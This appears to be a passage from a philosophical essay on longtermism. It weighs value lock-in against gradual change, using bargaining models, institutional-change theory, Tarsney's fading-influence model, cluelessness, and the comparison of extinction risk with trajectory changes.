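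The global divergence has slowed. Among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, national values became more distinctive between the first two decades but not significantly more so between the last two. Jackson and Medvedev warn that other questions, or another period, might have given a different result. Forty years is too short to show whether values will converge over thousands of years, but the study is a good reason not to assume that trade, wealth and contact will be enough to make them converge.

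### Trade between value systems

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. Trade would require only a minority of people to hold the right moral view and want to promote it, perhaps as few as one in a million, or about 8,000 people today. Suppose most people want a pleasant world on a familiar scale, while a small group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

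Nash's solution shows how large the gains can be. Suppose one party values resources in proportion to their amount. The other is easily satisfied, and gets half of its maximum value from the first 1% of resources and 91% of it from the first 10%. If they have equal bargaining strength, the solution gives about 91% of the resources to the first party and 9% to the second, and each gets about 90% of its maximum value. An equal split would give the first party only 50% of its maximum and the second 98%.

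In this case, influence is no longer proportional to bargaining power. An extra point of bargaining power brings the first party only about 0.2 points of resources, because it already has most of them and the second party values its own last few percent most. When some parties are easily satisfied, a good compromise leaves everyone with less to gain from seeking power.

Trade helps much less when every party's wants are unlimited. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two such parties might do about as well keeping their own resources as trading them, unless some "hybrid good" satisfies both. People who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom, for example, could build a society of beings with plenty of each. But similar values do not always make trade easier. Two people who think worship is supremely important but worship different gods may have less to offer each other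 than either has to offer an environmentalist.

### Threats

Each party's share of a bargain also depends on what would happen without one. In Nash's solution, each party first gets what it could secure by itself, and only the rest is divided according to bargaining strength. Suppose two equally strong parties could each secure 20% without a deal. They split the remaining 60% evenly, so each ends up with 50%. If the first party could secure 30% by itself, its final share would rise to 55%. It would also get 55% if it instead cut the other party's fallback from 20% to 10%, so a party can gain as much by harming its rival's prospects as by improving its own.

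MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he agrees, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

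Threats that people do carry out could be far worse. Suppose 1% of all resources went into carrying out the worst possible threats. If good and bad things count equally, the future loses two percentage points of its value, one because those resources produce nothing good and one because they do harm. But if bad things count a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs everything good that the other 99% achieves. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth, and that other researchers publish little about them because spreading the idea can make threats more likely. The two are also unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether it would last.

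### Thresholds inside a compromise

A proportional division can therefore depend on decisions that are not proportional at all, and this gives critics of Baumann some good replies.

One such decision is who takes part. Suppose only groups with at least 5% of the world's power get a seat in the negotiations. A group with 4.9% gets nothing, and a group with 5% gets 5% of the resources, so the last 0.1 points of power are worth fifty times as much as usual. Other groups can't get a seat with any amount of effort, so they gain from a compromise only if one of the negotiators cares about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that past victims of discrimination could protest and strike, but that chickens can't, and that people could design digital minds never to complain.

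How much a view gets also depends on the decision rule. A view with 10% of the power gets 10% of the resources under proportional division but may get nothing under majority rule. In that case, switching to proportional division gains its supporters as much as doubling their power under proportional division would. A majority can also ban things that it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of psychedelic drugs, which are banned in most rich countries but arguably do little harm to society.

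The outcome also depends on when the shares become permanent. In the earlier example, two value systems started equal and one grew 1% faster every year. The faster one has 73% of the power if they fix their shares after 100 years, and 88% if they wait 200. The timing also affects how easy people are to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a bargain made now could give many people most of what they want through ordinary goods, whereas people who are already very rich may have wants that grow without limit. Because nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, people might agree today to a fair process that they would reject once they knew.

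Threats could be another case with a threshold. A ban may remove most of the incentive to make them if every major power enforces it, but may protect nobody if one major power ignores it.

These replies show that a world of compromise can still have decisive moments, even if the final division looks smooth. They don't refute Baumann, because some bargains have no such moments. Political participation has often widened gradually, as when countries extended the vote to one group after another. Hidden thresholds also don't increase leverage on average, for the reason given in the discussion of contests. But the replies suggest that altruists who expect a compromise should look closely at the rules of the bargain before spending everything on a larger share.

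### Compromises that keep changing

A bargain that nobody can enforce may not last long enough for its shares to matter. The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that institutions often change through small steps that add up to a transformation. Britain's Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the House of Lords, which was full of hereditary aristocrats, but never did so despite several opportunities in the twentieth century. A Liberal government reduced the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one later removed most of the hereditary members. The chamber has since become a significant defender of civil liberties, although no single reform made it one.

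Mahoney and Thelen describe four kinds of institutional change, all of which can be gradual:

| Kind of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules take over from old ones | Markets in China gradually overtaking state control |
| Layering | People add new rules alongside the old | Voluntary pensions added to public ones in Europe |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while the world changes | Japan's ruling party neglecting to give growing cities more seats |
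| Conversion | People put old rules to new uses | The YMCA turning from a religious mission to wider community work |

(Drift here means a change in what a rule does, which need not involve any change in values.) Which kind of change occurs depends on whether defenders of the old rules can veto changes and how much freedom officials have to interpret the rules. Reformers facing strong vetoes usually have to work by layering or wait for drift, but when vetoes are weak they can replace clear rules outright and reinterpret vague ones.

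Compromises are especially open to reinterpretation. When Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, it gave the new equal employment commission little power because a stronger version would not have passed. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and the courts read the law broadly. The result was one of the strongest systems of affirmative action in the world, which would have been hard to predict from the 1964 compromise.

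Mahoney and Thelen's cases support Baumann's view that large changes need no decisive moment. Mahoney and Thelen also report that researchers in important strands of the literature regard self-reinforcing lock-in as rare. But if compromises never stop changing, their effects may not last, and gradual change would not produce the predictable influence that Baumann associates with settling. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020), in *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, offer a middle position they call "path-dependent change". They think most institutions change constantly, but that earlier choices can still shape how those institutions develop and respond to shocks.

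Mahoney and Thelen set out to explain gradual change, so we can't use their examples to judge how common it is compared with sudden change. Their examples also come from institutions run by people, where change often starts in the gap between a rule and how officials apply it. That gap might be much smaller in an institution that could ask a preserved copy of its founders what they meant.

### Stability in stages

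Finnveden and colleagues suggest how AI could make a compromise last. Groups that disagree could jointly design AI systems to pursue a set of goals representing all of them, and give these systems enough military power to enforce the deal. Many agreements between rivals have failed because the side that later grew stronger had a reason to break its word. With AI enforcement, the parties in the bargaining model would keep their agreed shares even if the balance of power changed.

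A dominant group wouldn't have to secure permanent stability all at once. As in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", it could start with a few secure decades and extend them in stages as it learned how to build more stable AI. If AI made technology and politics move much faster, a person might live through as many wars and shifts of power in one year as people now see in a lifetime or more. Leaders would then want more stability simply to survive and stay in office.

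Finnveden and colleagues point out that much of the cost of this seemingly gradual process could come at the start, for example in setting up central enforcement of treaties or constant checks on the most important AI systems. After that, keeping society stable for ten or a hundred times as long might cost little more. If so, the people who design the first stage could have far more influence than those who extend it, even though the first stage only promises a few decades of stability.

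In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding argues that AI could come to dominate society over many decades or even centuries, and that values could become locked in during such a slow transition too. He sees no clear reason to think the stakes are higher in sudden transitions, though people often prioritize them for that reason. He also suggests that altruists may be more likely to succeed, and less likely to do accidental harm, when change is slow. Vinding expects slow change, but his argument would also matter to someone who thinks it is only possible.

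Vinding also questions whether concentrated power gives altruists more leverage. An altruist who wants to influence the one AI system that will dominate the world may have to identify it in advance. Suppose there are ten candidates, each equally likely to win. An altruist can either improve the values of one of them by ten points or improve an institution in a way that makes whichever system wins one point better. Both options are worth one point in expectation, so working on a single system is better only for someone who can tell which one will win. Vinding thinks that laws, institutions and widely shared values could be promising things to work on in a world where many agents hold power, because they influence all of those agents at once.

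### Where the stakes are highest

MacAskill and Moorhouse resist the conclusion that people should seek more power if everyone's share of the future depends on it. They compare three possibilities: almost nobody's values would converge, even in good conditions; humans would converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens; or a large fraction of humans, AIs and aliens would all converge. They think the second, which many people believe, is the least likely, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow set of values. Human convergence would require something outside human nature, such as very strong moral arguments, and that would probably work on other kinds of minds too.

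Suppose nobody converges. Someone who holds a billionth of the world's power might, thanks to trade, expect a future worth a hundred-millionth of what they could achieve with all the power. Seeking power all their life might multiply this by a hundred, which would add about one part in a million to the value of the future. Now suppose that convergence is broad, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 10% of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then add the same amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a person who devoted their life to improving the chance of survival could raise it by more than that, so they recommend acting mainly on the assumption that broad convergence is possible.

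The comparison depends on their guess about what one life's work can achieve, and they give no evidence for that guess. It also treats a millionth of the value that one person cares about as equal to a millionth of the value that nearly everyone would come to recognise. MacAskill adds that he would probably care more about the distant future if convergence were broad, but he considers this reason much more debatable.

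Broad convergence also resembles the model with a single fixed point, which here is the correct set of values. The effects of campaigns for particular moral opinions would then fade, so protecting survival and people's freedom to reflect would do more good.

Even if nobody converges and influence is merely proportional, a small influence may still be worth having. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the value of humanity's future as a curve over time. The total value is the area under the curve, and the value of changing it is the area between the old curve and the new one. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives, raising the whole curve by a millionth of its height would be worth 10^18 average lives.

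## Predictable influence and large influence

An improvement can make humanity's whole future a millionth better only if it lasts. Baumann concedes that even a gradual lock-in would help with this by making our influence more predictable. But more predictable influence isn't always larger, and someone who maximises expected value may see no reason to prefer a likely small benefit to an unlikely large one.

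Baumann says the effect of a small push in a civilisation that never settles could shrink over time, stay the same size or grow. If it stays the same or grows, he sees no obvious reason why our impact should be smaller than it would be if the civilisation did settle, though it would be harder to make that impact predictably good.

### A push followed by random shocks

Let x measure how good a society's moral values are, and suppose that a campaign raises x by 1. Each year afterwards, unforeseen events change x by a random amount with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The campaign also affects which events happen, so these yearly changes differ from those that would have occurred without it.

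After n years, the campaign's effect is the original 1 plus the difference between the two series of shocks. It has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2n). If the shocks follow a normal distribution and all change stops after n years, the chance that the campaign has left x higher than it would otherwise have been is

Φ(1/√(2n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The chance is about 76% if change stops after one year, 53% after 100 years and 50.3% after 10,000. The expected effect is 1 in all three cases, so an early lock-in makes the campaign much more reliable without adding anything to its expected effect.

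An early lock-in also tends to make the actual effect smaller. The standard deviation of the effect is 1.4 after one year and 141 after 10,000 years. A campaign 10,000 years before lock-in will probably change the final outcome greatly, but it is almost as likely to make the outcome worse as better.

This depends on the campaign changing which shocks occur. If the same shocks happened either way, the campaign's effect would stay at exactly 1 forever. But even a trivial act, such as helping an old lady across the road (Greaves's example in *Cluelessness*), can change who is born. Greaves rejects the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's idea that remote consequences fade like ripples on a pond. She also denies that they cancel out, because a random walk tends to end up further from where it started the longer it goes on.

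The table compares Baumann's three cases, with the same yearly shocks in each. Each cell gives the effect that a push of 1 is expected to have when change stops, followed by the chance that the actual effect is in the intended direction.

| Years until change stops | Effect shrinks by 10% a year | Effect persists | Effect grows by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9; 74% | 1; 76% | 1.01; 76% |
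| 10 | 0.35; 55% | 1; 59% | 1.10; 59% |
| 100 | 0.00003; 50% | 1; 53% | 2.7; 54% |

If society pulls x back toward a norm, the expected effect itself fades, and an early lock-in preserves it. If effects grow, an early lock-in cuts the growth short. It makes the influence more reliable but smaller. (In the growing case, the chance of ending up in the intended direction never falls below about 54%, because the push has longer to grow than any of the shocks that follow it.)

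The middle column assumes that x can wander without limit, but each of Baumann's variables lies between 0 and 1. If x moves at random within limits and turns back whenever it reaches one, the effect of its starting point gradually fades to nothing. With a range 100 times as wide as a typical yearly shock, a push near the middle keeps about half of its expected effect after 2,000 years and 1% after 10,000.

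The martingale convergence theorem generalizes this point. If a quantity is bounded and its expected future value always equals its present value, it must eventually settle down, as the share of red balls does in Pólya's urn. So a push to something like a share of power can't keep its full expected effect forever from every starting point unless the share eventually settles. For such features, Baumann's case of a constant effect without convergence can last a long time but not indefinitely.

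### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Tarsney has made the most detailed attempt to calculate how much fading matters. In the 2020 draft of the paper, Tarsney uses the name "Weak Attractors" for the worry that we might raise the chance of a good state a century from now without raising its chance a million years from now. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the published version, mentions in a footnote a random walk very like the campaign example, but its main model covers states that last until something ends them.

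Tarsney imagines a philanthropist with $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The philanthropist could instead spend it on making human extinction less likely. The benefit would last until some event made it irrelevant whether the effort had succeeded. This could be a later catastrophe that destroys our civilisation, or the arrival of a new one, from Earth or elsewhere, that would have replaced ours if we had died out. Tarsney assumes that these events occur at a constant average rate of r per year, so the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt).

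The expected value of the effort is then

p × ∫ (E + S × N(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. The integral begins after that period. E is the value per year of civilisation on Earth, S is its value per year around each star other than the Sun, and N(t) is the number of those stars settled by year t. If settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, N(t) grows roughly with the cube of time. If nobody leaves the solar system, N(t) is zero and the formula becomes approximately p × E / r, as long as a cancelling event is likely before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

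Tarsney chooses most of the numbers to be unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on survival for a thousand years, they would raise its probability by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours of work available in that time, so p, the resulting increase in the probability of survival, is 2 × 10^−14. Earth continues to produce the equivalent of six billion years of healthy life annually. In the version with space settlement, people spread at a tenth of the speed of light and an average star supports 300 million of them.

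The results below are multiples of the good done by public health spending, so a figure above 1 favours work on survival.

| Cancelling events per year | Civilisation stays on Earth | Civilisation settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.12 | 1.5 billion |

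With space settlement, work on survival does more good if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. Without it, the threshold is about once every 83 million years. Tarsney considers this threshold extremely demanding, but the figure depends heavily on the pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion and the solar system eventually held 100 times as much value as today, a rate below 0.006 per year, or about one event every 170 years, would be enough.

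The result depends more on r than on any other number in the model. Without space settlement, the effort becomes about ten times as valuable if cancelling events are ten times rarer, until Earth's habitability limit begins to matter. With settlement, it can become ten thousand times as valuable, because a civilisation that lasts ten times as long also has time to reach up to a thousand times as many stars.

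In Tarsney's model, lock-in corresponds to a very low r, so it makes influence both larger and more predictable, even without a decisive moment. Baumann's distinction between predictable and large influence holds when drift only adds noise, but not when drift erases what people achieve. The stability mechanisms in *AGI and Lock-in* are reasons to think that r could become very low.

However, both outcomes have to last. Suppose a good constitution, once adopted, has a one in a million chance of collapsing each year, but a society without it has a one in 1,000 chance of adopting it each year. These rates add up, so adopting the constitution now makes a difference for only about a thousand years on average, and making it permanent would add little. Tarsney expects cancelling events to be more common for reforms of values and institutions than for extinction, because later generations can more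 easily undo such reforms, or achieve them if we fail. This is sensible for ordinary reforms, but it would not apply to values that a stable regime had made permanent.

Nobody knows r, so Tarsney averages over the possibilities. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one in 1,000 chance that cancelling events happen only once in a million years. The combined probability is one in a million. Multiplying it by the 47 million in the table still gives an expected value 47 times that of public health spending. The most stable futures can therefore account for most of the expected value even if they are unlikely. Tarsney is uneasy about depending on such tiny probabilities, and thinks the case for longtermism may rest on outcomes with a combined probability of 10^−18 or less.

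### Wanting to be sure of making a difference

Many altruists would rather do a modest amount of good for certain than take a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe a donor, Evie, who believes that reducing extinction risk does the most good in expectation, but that her $1,000 has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. If she is averse to the risk of making no difference, she will give to global health instead.

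This differs from ordinary risk aversion, as Greaves explained to 80,000 Hours. Someone who is risk-averse about how the world turns out may strongly want to reduce the risk of extinction, since extinction is one of the worst outcomes. Evie's reluctance makes sense only if she is averse to the risk that her own contribution will be wasted.

Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with pure benevolence. In one of their examples, a coin toss determines how good the world is. If the agent does nothing, the world is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A raises these to 20 and 10, so she is certain to make a difference of 10. Option B leaves heads at 10 but raises tails to 21, so she has a 50% chance of making no difference. A sufficiently risk-averse agent will choose A. But A gives the world an even chance of being worth 10 or 20, and B gives it an even chance of 10 or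 21, so anyone who cares only about the world should choose B.

The same objection applies to the campaign for better moral values. Its effect after 10,000 years has a standard deviation of 141, which could put off anyone who is afraid of doing harm. But the campaign leaves the spread of possible values of x unchanged and moves the whole distribution up by 1. If a higher x is always better, even someone who is very risk-averse about how the world turns out should support the campaign.

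Aversion to making no difference can also make a group do worse by everyone's standards. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two lives for certain but does some slight harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none. If both donors choose risky projects, exactly one project succeeds, so together they save four lives for certain, without the harm. Yet each donor may choose the safe project to avoid being the one who saves nobody.

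These are strong arguments against treating personal reliability as a moral aim, at least for someone who only wants to make the world better. They don't show that everyone has to maximise expected value. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving* explores alternatives that allow people to avoid risk, or to avoid gambles whose probabilities are unclear. Greaves and colleagues also leave room for other motives, such as wanting a meaningful life.

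An altruist who wants to be sure of making a difference should hope for the gradual convergence that Baumann describes. Suppose one action raises the chance that a permanent constitution will be good rather than bad from 50% to 51%, and another moves a lasting compromise 1% of the way from the bad constitution toward the good one. If value increases in proportion, the two actions have the same expected effect, but the first makes no difference in about 99 cases out of 100, while the second always makes a small one. A decisive moment can make influence less predictable even though the outcome lasts as long.

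### Cluelessness

The campaign example assumes that unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad. The philosopher James Lenman doubts that we are entitled to assume this. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he argues that many of the most important actions, and a great many trivial ones, affect who will exist. Such actions typically have massive consequences that nobody can foresee, and the foreseeable consequences are tiny by comparison. Lenman concludes that consequences are a poor guide to what we should do.

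Greaves accepts most of the premises but not the conclusion. She agrees that we can rarely be much more than 50% confident that one action will turn out better than another. But for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they cancel out, and the expected value depends only on the effects we can foresee.

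Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, on which we should give equal probability to possibilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle can yield contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about the colours of the covers, the chance of red seems to be one half when we compare "red" with "not red", but much lower when we list red, blue, green and so on separately. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted form of the principle. Medical statistics and bets on a coin we have never seen depend on similar reasoning. Her reply is convincing in the case of the old lady, because each story has an exact counterpart.

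If she is right, ignorance of this simple kind gives an expected-value maximiser no reason to prefer lock-in. Greaves thinks the harder cases are those in which our evidence about the indirect effects points both ways, which she calls "complex" cluelessness. For example, bednets save children from malaria, which probably also increases the population for generations. There are serious arguments both for and against a larger population, and they are not symmetrical.

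She suggests representing it with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose an action does 1 unit of good directly and has a side effect worth either +10 or −10. If an altruist can say only that the chance of the good side effect is between 40% and 60%, the action's expected value lies anywhere between −1 and 3, so it may or may not be worth doing. Now suppose lock-in stops the side effect's growth at +3 or −3. The expected value then lies between 0.4 and 1.6, so the action is worth doing on every probability in the range.

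This is the best reason for an altruist who cares about expected value to want predictability for its own sake. When the probabilities are imprecise, there may be no single expected value to maximise, and lock-in can settle whether an action is worth taking, but only if it cuts off side effects before they grow. Lock-in that preserves them at full size doesn't help. Lock-in also doesn't resolve disagreement about which outcome is better, since we can know that a constitution will last a million years without knowing whether it is a good one.

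It is unclear what people should do when the range includes both good and bad expected values. One rule permits any action that is best under at least some of the probabilities, which makes the choice seem as trivial as one between identical options. A stricter rule permits only actions that are best under all of them, so it may permit nothing. Greaves prefers to say that it is indeterminate which actions are permitted, because this best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. But she notes that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting evidence, and most people make these decisions without despair.

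*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that the simple and complex cases really differ, and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks. Burch-Brown (2014) is more optimistic in *Clues for Consequentialists*, arguing on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even if we can't trace the effects of each act. That may be true of honesty or education over a few generations, but it is much harder to establish for effects in the year one million, because we have no statistics on effects that distant.

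Tarsney thinks the obstacle to influencing the far future is a lack of knowledge, not power. An ordinary person who knew the exact chances of every consequence could write a book telling key people what to do, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to make them obey. If Tarsney is right, lock-in helps partly by reducing how much people need to know. To affect a constitution that will become permanent in ten years, they need to understand the politics of that decade and what makes a constitution good.

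### Learning from results

Predictable effects are also easier to learn from, and learning can increase the expected effect of later actions. Suppose one of two policies raises x by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing blindly has an expected effect of 0. Suppose one country then tries one of the policies while a similar country doesn't, and random shocks affect both as in the campaign example. If people compare the countries after one year, they identify the better policy 76% of the time, and each later use of the policy they choose has an expected effect of 0.52. If they wait 100 years, they are right 53% of the time, and the expected effect is 0.06.

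The existing evidence about long-range forecasting is discouraging. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* cites a study by Fye and colleagues (2013) that found that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses. It also cites psychologist Philip Tetlock's claim that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined toward chance within five years, though it notes that they still did significantly better than chance. There seems to be no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so nobody can check how well people predict on the timescales that matter most to longtermists.

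Permanent lock-in would make results easier to interpret, because later shocks would no longer obscure them, but the same civilisation could never act on what it learned. Temporary stability would be more useful for learning. If a constitution stays fixed for fifty years and then comes up for review, people can see how it has worked and change it.

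## Very large impact without lock-in

Lock-in can make an altruist's influence last, but it may not be the main way to do an enormous amount of good. Preventing human extinction and eradicating a disease are obvious alternatives. Before comparing them with lock-in, we need to know whether they are separate from it.

### Does extinction count as lock-in?

Finnveden and colleagues count extinction as a form of lock-in, which fits their definition because extinction eliminates almost every possible future for humanity at once. Other writers treat the two as separate. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) treats catastrophe as one of four types of future, alongside continuing much as now, transformation by technology and expansion into space. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least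 as likely as extinction, a comparison that only makes sense if the two are distinct.

The claim that lock-in is the main source of very large impact is much easier to defend if extinction counts as lock-in. Extinction is the clearest example of an outcome that one event could cause and nobody could undo. If it doesn't count, defenders of the claim have to show that permanently fixing values, institutions or shares of space matters more than survival.

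In a written debate, the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), Mogensen argued that extinction lasts, whereas improvements to values and institutions are unlikely to last unless lock-in comes soon. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction is at least as likely.

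Estimates of the risk of extinction vary widely, partly because people disagree about who would count as a survivor. The symposium's question covered all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI. Fin Moorhouse put the chance of its extinction this century at much less than 1%, because he found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, doubted that such an AI would matter morally and put the risk at about 90%. MacAskill estimated a 1% to 5% chance of a disaster that kills humans and most other mammals and after which technological intelligence never evolves again.

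Preventing extinction has enormous long-run value only if civilisation later becomes safe and stays safe, so that value depends on a persistent state, as the case for lock-in does. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, forever. Humanity can then expect to last about 100 centuries, so removing this century's risk adds 1% of 100 centuries, or one century. If the risk is 10% per century, humanity can expect to last only ten centuries, and removing this century's risk again adds one. But if the risk falls almost to zero after this century, and humanity would then last 10,000 centuries, removing a 1% risk now adds 100 centuries.

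### Who might replace us

As mentioned earlier, MacAskill thinks another species or aliens might replace us, which makes extinction look less special still. If we put each chance at 50%, close to his estimates, there is a 25% chance that nobody replaces us. If a replacement would be worth q times as much as human civilisation, the value of preventing extinction, as a fraction of its value without replacements, is

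1 − 0.75q

If replacements would be as good as us, this is 0.25, which gives MacAskill's figure of a 75% reduction. If they would be half as good, it is about 0.63. If they would be more than a third better than us, it is negative, and our survival would make the long-run future worse. Valuing human survival for its long-run effects therefore requires comparing our civilisation with those that might replace it, as well as with empty space.

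The chance of another species taking over is very uncertain. Mogensen finds it reasonably plausible that evolution does not tend to repeatedly produce technological cultures like ours, which build on their own discoveries. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They criticise the older model, in which human origins required several steps that were each very improbable in the time available. They propose that there may have been no such steps, and that intelligent life had to wait for Earth's environment to become suitable. If they are right, a planet that is already suitable might produce another technological species fairly quickly. But Forethought's *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*, warns in a footnote that the likeliest ways of ending intelligent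 life on Earth would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability.

The two chances are also linked. If no other species on Earth ever develops technology, that is some evidence that technological intelligence rarely evolves, which makes aliens less likely too. Suppose such intelligence is equally likely to evolve easily or with difficulty. Each kind of replacement has a 90% chance in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. Each then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that nobody replaces us is 41%, rather than the 25% it would be if the two chances were independent. If the replacements would be as good as us, preventing extinction would lose 59% of its value instead of 75%.

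AI takeover is a different case because the AI would itself replace humanity. MacAskill points out that it would probably go on building a civilisation after disempowering or killing humans. Anyone who thinks AI takeover would be bad for the very long run must therefore think an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no good reason to trust that judgement while refusing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

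This is a strong reply to people who think that only extinction has lasting effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they should prioritise the survival of any civilisation that humans started, even one run by AI. Preventing AI takeover would not serve that aim. The idea that extinction is lock-in is also harder to maintain if another civilisation might replace ours. Human extinction would then settle humanity's fate but leave open much of what will happen in our part of the cosmos.

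### Surviving and doing well

MacAskill and Assadi separate the benefits of survival from those of a better future. For an action x and a baseline b, in which the altruist simply wastes the available time or money, P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. (An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.) The action's overall impact is then

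(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the surviving futures better or worse.

They illustrate the formula with a world in which terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. Suppose the future is worth 1 if humanity survives without the government. The government's existential impact is then 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Overall, the government lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

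The philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In this case, following it would mean choosing the worse option. MacAskill and Assadi chose the 5% for illustration, but the example shows that the rule can go wrong. If we also assume a 75% chance of an equally good replacement, the expected loss from extinction would be only a quarter as large, and the government would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of more than 20%.

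The result also depends on the assumption that the government's bad effects hold "at all future times". If every century is equally valuable and these effects last for only a tenth of the future, the government lowers total value by 0.5%, which is less than the 1% risk it removes. The bad effects have to last for more than a fifth of the future to outweigh the benefit. So the example shows lock-in mattering more than extinction, and does not support the idea that trajectory impact can be very large without lock-in.

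Trajectory impact also requires surviving futures to differ a lot in value, and some moral views imply that they don't. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace. Few people would give it up for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that the utopia has a good part of the greatest possible value. If most surviving futures come close to that, survival is nearly all that matters.

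But if value grows in proportion to population, the opposite follows. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach, so a utopia that stayed in one of them would achieve almost none of the possible value. At the symposium, MacAskill said that this was, for him, the most problematic feature of classical utilitarianism. Limiting how good a future can be also raises a difficulty, because there seems to be no similar limit on how bad it can be. A future with ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. Making the worst futures less terrible could then be more important than survival, even if good futures hardly differ in value.

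MacAskill personally estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, lock-in and similar effects matter more than survival, even if extinction doesn't count as lock-in.

### Moving the curve of value

Some changes could affect the whole future without fixing anything. Ord describes four idealised changes to the curve that shows humanity's value over time.

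- An **advancement** moves the curve earlier, so that humanity might reach every stage of its development a year sooner.
- A **speed-up** compresses the curve, so that 101 years of progress take only 100.
- A **gain** raises the curve by the same amount at every time. Saving a species could be a gain if its value is proportional to how long it survives.
- An **enhancement** raises the curve by the same proportion at every time, for example if better values made every year 1% more valuable.

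Let v₀ be the value of the present year, v₁ the value of the last year, v̄ the average yearly value, and T the number of years humanity lasts. In the table, d is the size of a shift and g is the factor by which something grows. The example assumes T = 1 million, v₀ = 1, v̄ = 8 and v₁ = 10, so the whole future is worth 8 million.

| Change | Value added | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | (v₁ − v₀) × d | 9 |
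| Speed-up of 1% | (v₁ − v̄) × (1 − 1/g) × T | About 20,000 |
| Gain of 1% of today's value | d × T | 10,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | (g − 1) × v̄ × T | 80,000 |
| 1% increase in the chance of survival, such as from 80% to 80.8% | (g − 1) × v̄ × T | 80,000 |

These figures apply if humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of a natural disaster. If faster progress also brings the end forward, the one-year advancement is worth −1 and the 1% speed-up about −79,000. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of a technology that inevitably leads to extinction shortly after its discovery. Advancing progress by a year would then bring extinction forward by a year too.

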